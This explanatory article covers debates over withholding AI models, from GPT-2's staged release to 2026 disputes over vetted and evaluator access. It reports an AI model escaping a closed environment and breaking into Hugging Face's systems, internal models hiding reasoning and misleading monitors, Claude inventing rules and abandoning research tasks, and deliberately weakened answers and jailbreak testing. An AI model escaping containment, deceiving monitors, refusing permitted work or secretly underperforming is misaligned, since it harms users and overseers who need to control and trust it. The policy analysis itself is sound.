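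That is weak evidence. The investment came after the headlines, but nothing in these accounts shows that Microsoft invested because of them. The accounts also include no internal message in which anyone at OpenAI proposes to frighten people for profit. The press campaign fits either motive, since a lab needs publicity to start a public debate just as much as to attract donations. Robin told Shevlane that AI researchers may not be the people who have to solve the wider problem of misuse. If so, OpenAI had a reason to address the public even if it gained nothing by it. Lowe said nobody could know that money and influence were not OpenAI's main aims, but knew many of the people there and so was inclined to trust the lab.

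It is also unclear how many people believed the theory. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described "publicity stunt" as the main response that news and Twitter had selected for, and noted that Twitter favours anger. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of what OpenAI had done.

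Even if OpenAI did want publicity, its warning could have been correct. Lowe argued that the issues deserved serious attention even if the lab had raised them mainly out of greed or for hype. A motive to exaggerate does make a warning less informative. For example, someone might think that a new model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and that the lab would warn the public nine times in ten if it were. If the lab likes publicity so much that it would also warn nine times in ten about a harmless model, the warning should leave the chance of danger at one in ten. If it would warn only three times in ten about a harmless model, the warning should raise the chance to one in four. The warning should lower the chance only if the lab warns more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, which the publicity theory doesn't imply. The theory is a reason to ignore what the lab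 says and look for other evidence.

AI companies have faced the same suspicion since. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, people speculated that a sudden technical advance had caused the dispute. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* called that speculation a marketing boost, because it made the company's products seem "both powerful and fearsome". In 2026 critics made similar charges against Anthropic over Claude Mythos. That July, OpenAI announced that one of its models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported divided reactions to the press release. People could reasonably suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity, but the break-in had happened, and Hugging Face took part in the announcement.

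### Why researchers minded

To explain why AI researchers cared so much about a few lurid headlines, Shevlane treats the public's perception of AI as a common-pool resource. Economists use this term for things like fishing grounds, which many people depend on and any of them can deplete. All AI researchers benefit when the public trusts their field. A lab that makes a dramatic announcement gets the attention for itself, but if the announcement later looks foolish, the whole field loses trust.

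Researchers particularly feared an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up because the technology has not met its promises. One wrote on Twitter that overstating what an AI system can do, or how fast the field is moving, was like running up credit card debt with the public's trust, which the industry would someday have to repay. Another warned in 2020, though not about GPT-2 in particular, that people would stop taking researchers seriously if they talked about human-level AI after every breakthrough.

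These worries are mainly about excitement that ends in disappointment. Researchers were less explicit about why public fear would be harmful, but Shevlane suspects that this worry was also related to funding. When somebody pointed out that lip-reading software could be used for surveillance, a researcher complained that people developing it for patients with impaired speech would struggle to raise money. Anandkumar made a broader complaint to The Verge, saying that she deeply admired the people at OpenAI but that the work did not warrant so much media attention, which was unhealthy for both the field and the public.

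OpenAI had also broken an informal habit among AI researchers, most of whom, Shevlane found, play down the pace of progress when they speak to outsiders. Tyler, a Cambridge doctoral student, described two conversations about the risks and future of AI, a quiet one among researchers and another for the public. Researchers often say that "an AI did" something, but they correct journalists who write this because they think the public will take it literally. They readily tell people not to trust current systems, which fail in unexpected ways. Warning people that the speed of AI progress is itself a risk is much more controversial among them.

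Lowe mentions one researcher who said that DeepMind could have made a similar fuss about WaveNet, its program for producing lifelike speech, and had been more socially responsible for not doing so. DeepMind's first announcement of WaveNet did not discuss ethics. Other researchers joked that they had made amazing breakthroughs that were too dangerous to share. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Lowe worried that newcomers to the field would learn from jokes like these to dismiss the social effects of their work.

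OpenAI may have gained from public alarm, but its critics also had an interest in the matter, because calm protected their funding and kept outsiders from interfering. This does not make them wrong about GPT-2, just as a wish for publicity would not make OpenAI wrong. The warning about crying wolf only makes sense if a real danger may arise one day. It is an argument for saving warnings until they are needed, but it does not explain how anyone will know when that is.

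### Whether both criticisms can be right

The complaints that OpenAI slowed safety research and that it frightened people are hard to reconcile, because evidence for one tends to weaken the other. If GPT-2 was dangerous enough that outsiders urgently needed to study it, OpenAI had good reason to warn people about it. If it was an ordinary model that tens of labs could soon match, safety researchers lost little by waiting for the next one. They still lost the chance to check OpenAI's results and build on them, but that is a loss to science in general.

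Anandkumar made both criticisms and had a way of reconciling them. Anandkumar told The Verge that people might use AI to automate spam and misinformation, but that limiting access to this particular model would not solve the problem. On this view, the technology as a whole is dangerous, and one model makes little difference. That position is consistent, but if one model makes little difference to attackers, it is harder to argue that it would have made much difference to defenders.

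The critics' stronger argument is about future models. GPT-2 was weak, but its successors would be similar and more powerful, so it was ideal for researchers to study while it could do little harm. OpenAI started from nearly the same premise but drew the opposite conclusion, that it should practise withholding models while mistakes would matter little. CSET reports that people in AI policy welcomed this effort to develop norms even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Proving GPT-2 harmless would therefore not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which habit the field should form before a dangerous model arrived.

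EFF avoided the conflict between the two criticisms by not claiming to know how dangerous GPT-2 was. It wrote that because OpenAI had let journalists but not the public try the model, it was hard to say "just how advanced or scary" it really was. Argued this way, the criticisms support each other. If people outside a lab can't test a danger, they can't confirm or dismiss it, so researchers can't work on it properly and the public can't tell how worried to be.

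This applies to the sceptics as well as to OpenAI. Lipton judged GPT-2 from its paper. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, thought the "too dangerous" headlines overwrought and doubted that GPT-2 understood anything. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), she described trying a public version half the size of the full model. She typed in the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and the program continued with a fluent passage about brain damage and dead infants, citing two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. Mitchell wrote that she "began to understand why OpenAI hesitated".

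That passage took several attempts to get, and it went on to contradict itself by stating that vaccines may not cause autism. One person's trial also can't show whether such text would persuade anyone. Still, critics of hype tend to expect access to make a model look less frightening, and in this case it made the model look more frightening.

Outsiders can answer some questions about a model's dangers without access to it, and some would remain unanswered even with access. Rao's argument about spam filters, for example, depends on how the filters work, so it holds regardless of how well GPT-2 writes. Other questions require testing the model. The day after the announcement, Clark asked on Twitter how anyone should assess such risks and who should do it.

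A lab has to decide whether to publish a model before the testing has been done. Rao wanted OpenAI to prove the danger before it raised the alarm. OpenAI moved towards that position in 2025, when it described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage, who had since left the company, objected strongly. Brundage said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution in 2019, and that the company now seemed to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would act on a concern. Only the lab and the people it gives access to can gather that evidence while a model is unreleased, and a company with a product to sell has little reason to look for it.

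## The view that withholding is justified

Defenders of withholding point out that a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anybody knows what people will do with it. They think the developer should err toward withholding, because it can correct that mistake later by releasing the model. They rarely claim to know that a model is dangerous. Eric Zelikman, the Stanford student who replied to Hugh Zhang in The Gradient, thought GPT-2 probably would not break the internet but could make it a much worse place.

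### Publication is permanent and delay is not

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back weights it has published. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after learning that it had no right to sell them. It could do so only because its software ran the devices, and Shevlane points out that a lab has no such power over a model on somebody else's computer. Shevlane connects this to a dilemma from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology, which is that people usually learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to be withdrawn.

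Waiting to publish a model can be better than publishing it now, even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose a lab scores the benefits of publishing at 20 points, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that people will also use the model to do 100 points of harm. Publishing now is then worth 10 points on average, so the lab should publish if it has to make a final decision today. Now suppose it can wait six months, losing 3 points of benefit, and will know by then whether the model is dangerous. Nine times in ten it publishes late and gains 17 points, and otherwise it never publishes and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 15.3 points on average.

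The advantage disappears if the lab learns nothing while it waits, because it then faces the same choice six months later with 3 points fewer. The critics' complaint about shutting out researchers weakens the defence most on this point.

OpenAI's answer was staged release. It would publish a small version, watch what people did with it, and use what it learned to decide about the next size. Shevlane notes that watching the small model can't reveal everything, because there is only reason to hold back the large one if people could misuse it in ways they can't misuse the small one. But it can still reveal a good deal. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, in the same gradual way. Robin, who worked on OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that the team had worried about surveillance. People instead used CLIP to steer image-generating programs towards a described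 picture, a use the team had hardly considered.

### What defenders can do with the time

OpenAI explained the delay when it published the full GPT-2 in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) said that nine months had given researchers a chance to reduce the risks and the public time to learn to trust what they read a little less. In May 2019, OpenAI had also published text generated by all four sizes of the model, including the two largest, which it was still withholding, so that people could train detectors and look for biases. Outsiders could therefore test detectors on the full model's writing months before they could download it.

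Zelikman wanted withholding to give lawmakers time, because he doubted that people could simply adapt. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Fake comments had flooded the American dispute over net neutrality, the rules on how internet providers treat traffic, but they were easy to spot because they followed almost the same template. People paid to write comments avoid this repetition but are slow and expensive. A model could write any number of different short comments.

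He considered three ways readers might cope, and thought each would take away something they valued about the internet. Websites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity, and only about 0.1 per cent of Twitter's users were verified at the time. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but this would limit them to small circles and make open forums useless. Or they could write at greater length, since GPT-2 became incoherent in long pieces, but a better model would soon write coherently at length too.

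Zelikman said he would have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed that the law and the field would deal with the problem in any fixed period. He didn't believe this. He also thought a flat refusal would move people more than a promise to release the model once better laws were in place, which would sound like a threat. He headed this part of the essay "Legislation Needs Hype". For Zelikman, then, the public attention that other researchers complained of was part of what made withholding useful.

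Relying on lawmakers to act during the delay is risky, because if they don't, the public ends up alarmed and no better protected. It also gives a lab a reason to make its announcement sound grave.

### Practising before the danger is real

OpenAI's staff had wanted the field to practise caution before it mattered, and they expected to suffer for it. Cameron, the senior member of the lab, said they had expected it to go badly.

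This argument could persuade people whom the warnings about GPT-2 did not. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy. OpenAI's policy director explained to him in detail how propagandists might use it, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to make highly capable AI safe. Buck conceded that a program for generating babble would do little direct harm. But he was more concerned about the far more powerful systems that labs would one day build, and said labs would need to be able to delay releasing them without being punished. Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that he wanted a field in which a researcher who was unsure about a model could wait and nobody would "even think of making fun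 of them".

Zelikman likewise called GPT-2, whose consequences were real but limited, a good toy example for working out rules for harder cases. The CSET researcher who reported the favourable reaction among people in AI policy called the discussion OpenAI had started a step in the right direction. The researcher admitted, however, that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of the year.

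The argument's weakness is that it could justify withholding almost any model. If GPT-2's own danger hardly matters, no test of GPT-2 could show that OpenAI was wrong to withhold it, and a lab could give the same reason for withholding its later models. A lab that makes a habit of caution needs a rule for which models to withhold, and Shevlane explains why such a rule is hard to write. The lab has to identify an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available, but AI usually advances in small steps spread over many papers.

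A lab could honestly describe the same model as a small step or a leap, as two test results for GPT-2 show. Both use perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word as roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5, against a previous record of 18.3. One researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter by citing the 0.8 difference and adding that the model must be dangerous now. On LAMBADA, the test of finishing a long passage, Zelikman gave GPT-2's perplexity as 8.6, against a previous best of 99 and a human score of between 1 and 2.

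Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* described Claude Mythos Preview as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a company had delayed for fear of disrupting society. Gizmodo noted that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, were working at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. They may have brought the practice with them to Anthropic.

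### The developer's one chance to shape use

Once a lab has published a model's weights, it can do little to prevent misuse except ask people to use the model responsibly. When the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, in September 2019, it asked users not to promote violence, hatred or environmental destruction with it. Salesforce admitted in its paper that the request had no legal force. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had considered licences to prevent misuse, but that nobody could enforce them worldwide, for instance against an authoritarian government.

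Salesforce's researchers thought this showed how little the developer mattered. In a companion paper, which Shevlane quotes, they estimated that GPT-2 cost $250,000 to train, whereas fine-tuning BERT, a smaller model from Google, to answer questions cost about $3. They thought people would cheaply adapt any published model to purposes its makers had never imagined, so they wanted governance to include users instead of concentrating on the lab. Many of the academics Shevlane interviewed agreed. One compared AI to a pen, which somebody can use to stab a person in the eye, and said society decides whether a technology does harm.

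Robin started from the same difference in cost but drew the opposite conclusion. Because training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, there are few places where anyone can control a model before it is published and almost none afterwards. A lab that spends millions of dollars on training and then uploads the weights gives up its only opportunity to influence how people use the model.

Robin's reasoning seems better. Society may determine the effects of a technology, but society includes the lab, and the lab can act first. The argument depends on the model remaining hard to copy, since the lab loses its influence once people can download something just as good. It also supports keeping the weights private more than it supports denying all access, because a lab can let people use a model through an API and still stop those who misuse it.

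### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The critics had argued that publishing a dangerous model helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out what would have to be true for that to hold. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of war, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They list two factors that determine how much publication helps attackers:

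1. Counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, learn it from one another, or read it when somebody else publishes it.
2. Absorption and application capacity, meaning whether attackers can use what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand research, whether the publication contains everything they need, and whether they can turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack.

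They list five for defenders:

1. Counterfactual possession, meaning whether defenders would have found the insight themselves, or already knew about the danger.
2. Absorption and application capacity, as for attackers.
3. Resources for solution-finding, meaning how many more people will work on a defence because of the publication.
4. Availability of effective solutions. A weakness may be superficial or built into the system, defenders may or may not be able to detect an attack, and some attacks overwhelm any defence.
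5. The difficulty or cost of spreading the solution, which is lower when one organisation can impose it centrally or people adopt it readily.

Publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps strong researchers who had not quite reached it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help people who can run a model but can't afford to train it. OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-2 but withheld the weights, so this mostly delayed people with some skill and little money.

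Computer security has a strong habit of disclosure because publishing a flaw helps attackers little and defenders a lot, provided that the company responsible has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find a flaw in a web browser, for example, without help, because new flaws keep turning up in programs and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The company that makes the browser can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most copies of the browser install it automatically.

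The assessment is different on nearly every factor for a program that writes like a person. It exploits people's habit of assuming that a person wrote what they are reading. That habit is useful, and it has no maker who could patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this to a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No update can stop employees from recognising their boss by voice. A public warning would help somewhat, but people who become warier of false text may also stop believing true text.

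Detectors are the most promising defence, but attackers can use them too. The University of Washington group that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, tried discarding every article that its own detector caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the group trained the detector on many of them. Anyone with a free copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Also, the defenders who most need to know about such programs often don't need publication to learn about them. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers who could have made the discovery themselves.

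Shevlane and Dafoe also use a case from outside computing to show how a habit of disclosure can go wrong. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no cheap fix, because locks in buildings all over the world would have had to be changed by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible for following the customs of computer security, where patches are easy.

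Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They offer no measurements, and they leave out the other benefits of open science, which they say could outweigh a loss of security. But they do show that critics can't apply the conclusion from computer security to AI without checking whether a defence exists. A model like Claude Mythos, which finds software flaws, is closer to the browser case.

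### Whether somebody else will publish anyway

Defenders of withholding mostly concede that others will copy a withheld model. Zelikman expected a version of GPT-2 to be online within a few months. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated groups could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did, because the lab had already described it and released a small version.

They still saw some point in the delay, because attackers differ in skill and resources. Solaiman and colleagues sorted them into unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. Critics who say that attackers can build their own model usually have the last kind in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe call this cherry-picking, because withholding a model can delay many weaker groups even if it cannot delay a government.

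They also reply that a lab should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. One doctoral student told Shevlane that most research in the field was potentially harmful, but that "if I don't do it, someone else would". Every researcher can say this, and if they all act on it, the potentially harmful research gets done because each of them expected someone else to do it.

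The rule works well for choosing a norm, but less well for predicting what one lab will achieve by withholding. If everyone else publishes, a lab that withholds takes on the disadvantages and gains only the precedent. In practice, OpenAI did consider its rivals, and it timed its announcement partly because it expected Google to publish similar work.

How soon others catch up also depends on how much computing a model takes to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI finished in 2020, took more than a hundred times as much as GPT-2. Shevlane found that about two years after GPT-3 was trained, nobody had published an equivalent, whereas an equivalent of GPT-2 took only a few months. But needing more computing does not guarantee a long delay. The security leaders who protested against the ban on Claude Fable 5 in 2026 thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

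### Caution and commercial secrecy

It is hard to tell from the decision alone why a company has withheld a model, because it has to stop people from copying the model whether it wants to sell access or prevent misuse. Shevlane acknowledges that keeping GPT-3 behind an API may have begun mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

It is easier when the two motives conflict. In 2019 the chip company Nvidia trained a language model several times larger than GPT-2. It withheld the weights but published code that made such models much easier to train on its chips. Cameron thought Nvidia withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity. Aaron Gokaslan, a graduate student who had copied GPT-2, thought a high-school student with enough money could have used the code. Nvidia gave up very little by withholding the weights, which barely hindered an attacker with money.

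OpenAI's treatment of the GPT-3 paper looks more like real restraint, because the lab had something to lose by waiting. Cameron said that OpenAI delayed the paper by some months because of worries about more advanced AI, and that the wait was nerve-racking because another group could have published first and taken the credit.

The pressures were greater by 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when holding back a finished product is expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level its safety rules call "critical". Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level for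 cybersecurity. OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly soon, at first limiting only its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

A company's decision to withhold a model isn't wrong just because it also wants to hold off competitors, since withholding can prevent misuse whatever the motive. But concern about misuse doesn't justify hiding the results of safety tests or refusing access to trustworthy evaluators.

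### Models that only the developer uses

These arguments for withholding mostly concern what outsiders might do with a model. Withholding does not protect against dangers from the company that built the model, or from the model's own behaviour while the company uses it.

Companies now do much of their work with models that the public can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on an unreleased model to write code, run agents and generate data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

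The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were unreleased, so withholding them from the public did not prevent the attack. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cited a researcher who concluded from an analysis of the incident that agents now do too much for people to realistically monitor without using more AI.

That November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate inside both companies, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. Many employees no longer believed that the newest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning in tests, or had misled the people monitoring them about it. Some employees proposed using the most advanced models only internally, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An Anthropic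 spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility began in training and extended to its own use of its models.

This objection does not support publishing weights, because if a company can't control a model on its own computers, giving everyone copies would add other people's misuse to the existing danger. The objection suggests that withholding alone is too weak, and that a company worried enough to keep a model from the public should also restrict its own use of it, or not build it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described a compromise in which companies would offer the models' abilities only through limited products for business, science and mathematics. Researchers warned that internal testing and use would still carry risks.

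The objection also repeats EFF's complaint that outsiders can't judge a model they aren't allowed to examine. Mills's sources were anonymous, and readers can't test what they said about models that only their employers can run. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the report by saying that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to the news site IBTimes UK.

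## The view that vetted access can serve both safety and research

Instead of publishing a model or hiding it, a developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let approved outsiders work with the model there. Supporters of vetted access think this meets the main demands of both camps. Outside researchers can look for dangers early, as the critics of withholding wanted, and the developer can still cut off anyone who misuses the model. EFF's minimum demand in 2019 was full access for academics, which is close to this position.

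Whether vetted access can serve both safety and research depends largely on its terms. The University of Washington group that built Grover could have had a form of vetted access to GPT-2, but gave up on it because the terms ruled out the experiment it wanted to run.

### From the GPT-3 API to a scale of release

OpenAI tried vetted access on a larger scale with GPT-3. In June 2020 it began offering the model through an API, at first only to applicants it had approved. They could send GPT-3 thousands of prompts and study the answers, whereas most people had first seen the full GPT-2's output in samples that OpenAI had picked. But users still had only black-box access, and the API was a commercial product that suited companies building on GPT-3 better than people looking for its faults.

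OpenAI alone decided who got access. A 2021 proposal from Stanford University would have had a neutral board choose which researchers got early access to a new model. Unlike a developer choosing its own critics, a board with no product to sell would have no reason to favor gentle ones. It could also have heard an appeal from a group like the one at Washington. However, the developer would still decide how much the chosen researchers could do, because the board could only grant access that the developer agreed to provide.

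Solaiman's 2023 scale ranks release methods from fully closed to fully open by how much the developer provides. A model's level doesn't by itself determine how many people can use it. When OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, the model stayed at the same level, although far more people could use it.

By 2026 developers were also applying different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, have the same weights, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for the partners.

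### What researchers need from the developer

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators usually get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but they point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. What counts as appropriate depends on what the evaluators are trying to find out.

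| Question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Do readers believe what the model writes? | Many samples that nobody has hand-picked |
| Is the model biased, and what does it refuse to do? | Ordinary use of a version that doesn't change during the study |
| Can people get round its safeguards? | The version the public uses, and permission to attack it |
| How much could it help somebody do harm? | A version without safeguards |
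| Does it have a dormant harmful ability? | Fine-tuning |
| What inside the model produces a behaviour? | The weights, or a way to inspect and change internal activity |
| Did training reward the model for deceiving people? | Training records, copies saved during training, and staff who can explain them |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test of Mythos 5 that an ordinary customer could not have repeated, because Fable 5 would have sent most of the biology questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests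 that Mythos 5 can make up for missing expertise, which matters for judging whether it could help people make weapons.

Testers who want to know whether a model's safeguards work need access to the model with those safeguards on. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any request. Participants in a public reward scheme found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. This difference is evidence for giving access to more than one kind of tester.

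The developer must also decide who qualifies. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend important software, and planned a programme for a small number of biologists. It chose both groups for the good they could do with the model. Someone who studies how language models go wrong has a different purpose, and might not qualify for either programme.

Researchers also need to be able to publish what they find without the developer punishing them for it. A researcher who tries to make a model give dangerous instructions may look just like a criminal who wants those instructions, and may break the same rules. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* and an open letter signed by hundreds of people, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to give good-faith research legal protection, meaning the company won't sue, and technical protection, meaning it won't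 close the researcher's account for the testing. This would help people whom no company has vetted, with little added security risk, because they would be testing models already open to the public. It wouldn't help anyone study an unreleased model.

Developers worry that deep access will expose their secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access have often overlooked evaluators' privacy and security. If a company can read an evaluator's test questions, it could train its next model to pass the test. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to catch misuse. It has promised not to train models on this data, and evaluators who use the ordinary service have to trust that promise.

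### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Several companies limited new models to chosen users in 2026, including OpenAI with GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on 9 June was supposed to be more open, with the model available to everybody and only certain subjects off limits.

Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is notified. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would flag some harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

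Fable 5 at first gave secretly weakened answers to requests about building advanced language models, which researchers protested against. Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which listed three methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, pushing the network's internal activity in a chosen direction as it worked, or giving the model a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

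Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company later said it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in chips and language models.

AI researchers objected despite the small percentages, because the affected traffic came from people doing work like theirs. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!* in the newsletter The Batch. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently, Futurism reported. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted the visible limits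 on hacking and biology as frustrating but consistent. He asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research, and thought the hidden limits had more to do with protecting the company's lead than with safety.

People won't try to get round a limit they don't know about, which is one advantage to a developer of hiding it. But Anthropic had described this limit in its public system card, so a determined competitor could have known to look for it. The people most likely to suffer were those who had not read the card, which is more than 300 pages long.

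Visible limits soon replaced the hidden ones. Under them, an Opus model answers these requests too, while developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. The Batch also objected to even the visible limits, and compared them to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own.

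Making the limit visible solves the worst problem for safety research. A researcher who sees that Opus 4.8 answered a question can leave that answer out of a study of Fable 5, but still can't study how Fable 5 would have answered. Anthropic has since loosened some of its other restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a September update was to cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85 per cent, and those on cybersecurity by roughly 60 per cent per session for some users.

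The hidden limits also affected how people later interpreted the model's mistakes. In June, Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers were accusing the company of "secret sabotage". The accusation returned in November, when users complained that Claude was spoiling their machine-learning projects. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to do this and blamed excessive caution, in which the model makes up rules for itself during a long task and follows them too strictly. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the company had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, where Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63 per cent of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty.

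Anthropic had also trained Fable 5.2 to be worse at some tasks that could speed up the creation of new AI systems, and had said so publicly. Drew Breunig, who founded a software company, pointed out in Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* that a chatbot's apology for sabotage doesn't prove that sabotage happened, since chatbots apologise even when they were right. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. A bad answer could now be due to an ordinary error, an announced limit or a secret one, and only Anthropic could tell users which.

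### What evaluators asked for

Outside evaluators became more important after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and use its internal systems. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

On 18 September a network of testing organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions:

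1. Evaluators should be independent. An AI company should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different views and expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should only be able to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
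4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by endangering their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people had signed at publication. The signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; Miles Brundage, who defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019; and Stephen Casper, whose paper argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The signatories also asked companies to widen access for independent researchers who would never work inside a lab, and did not want embedding to replace that access.

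The third condition soon led to a dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without the company having editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text.

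This is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy the model and also explain why it learned to deceive people.

### The letter from dismissed OpenAI staff

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak and Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

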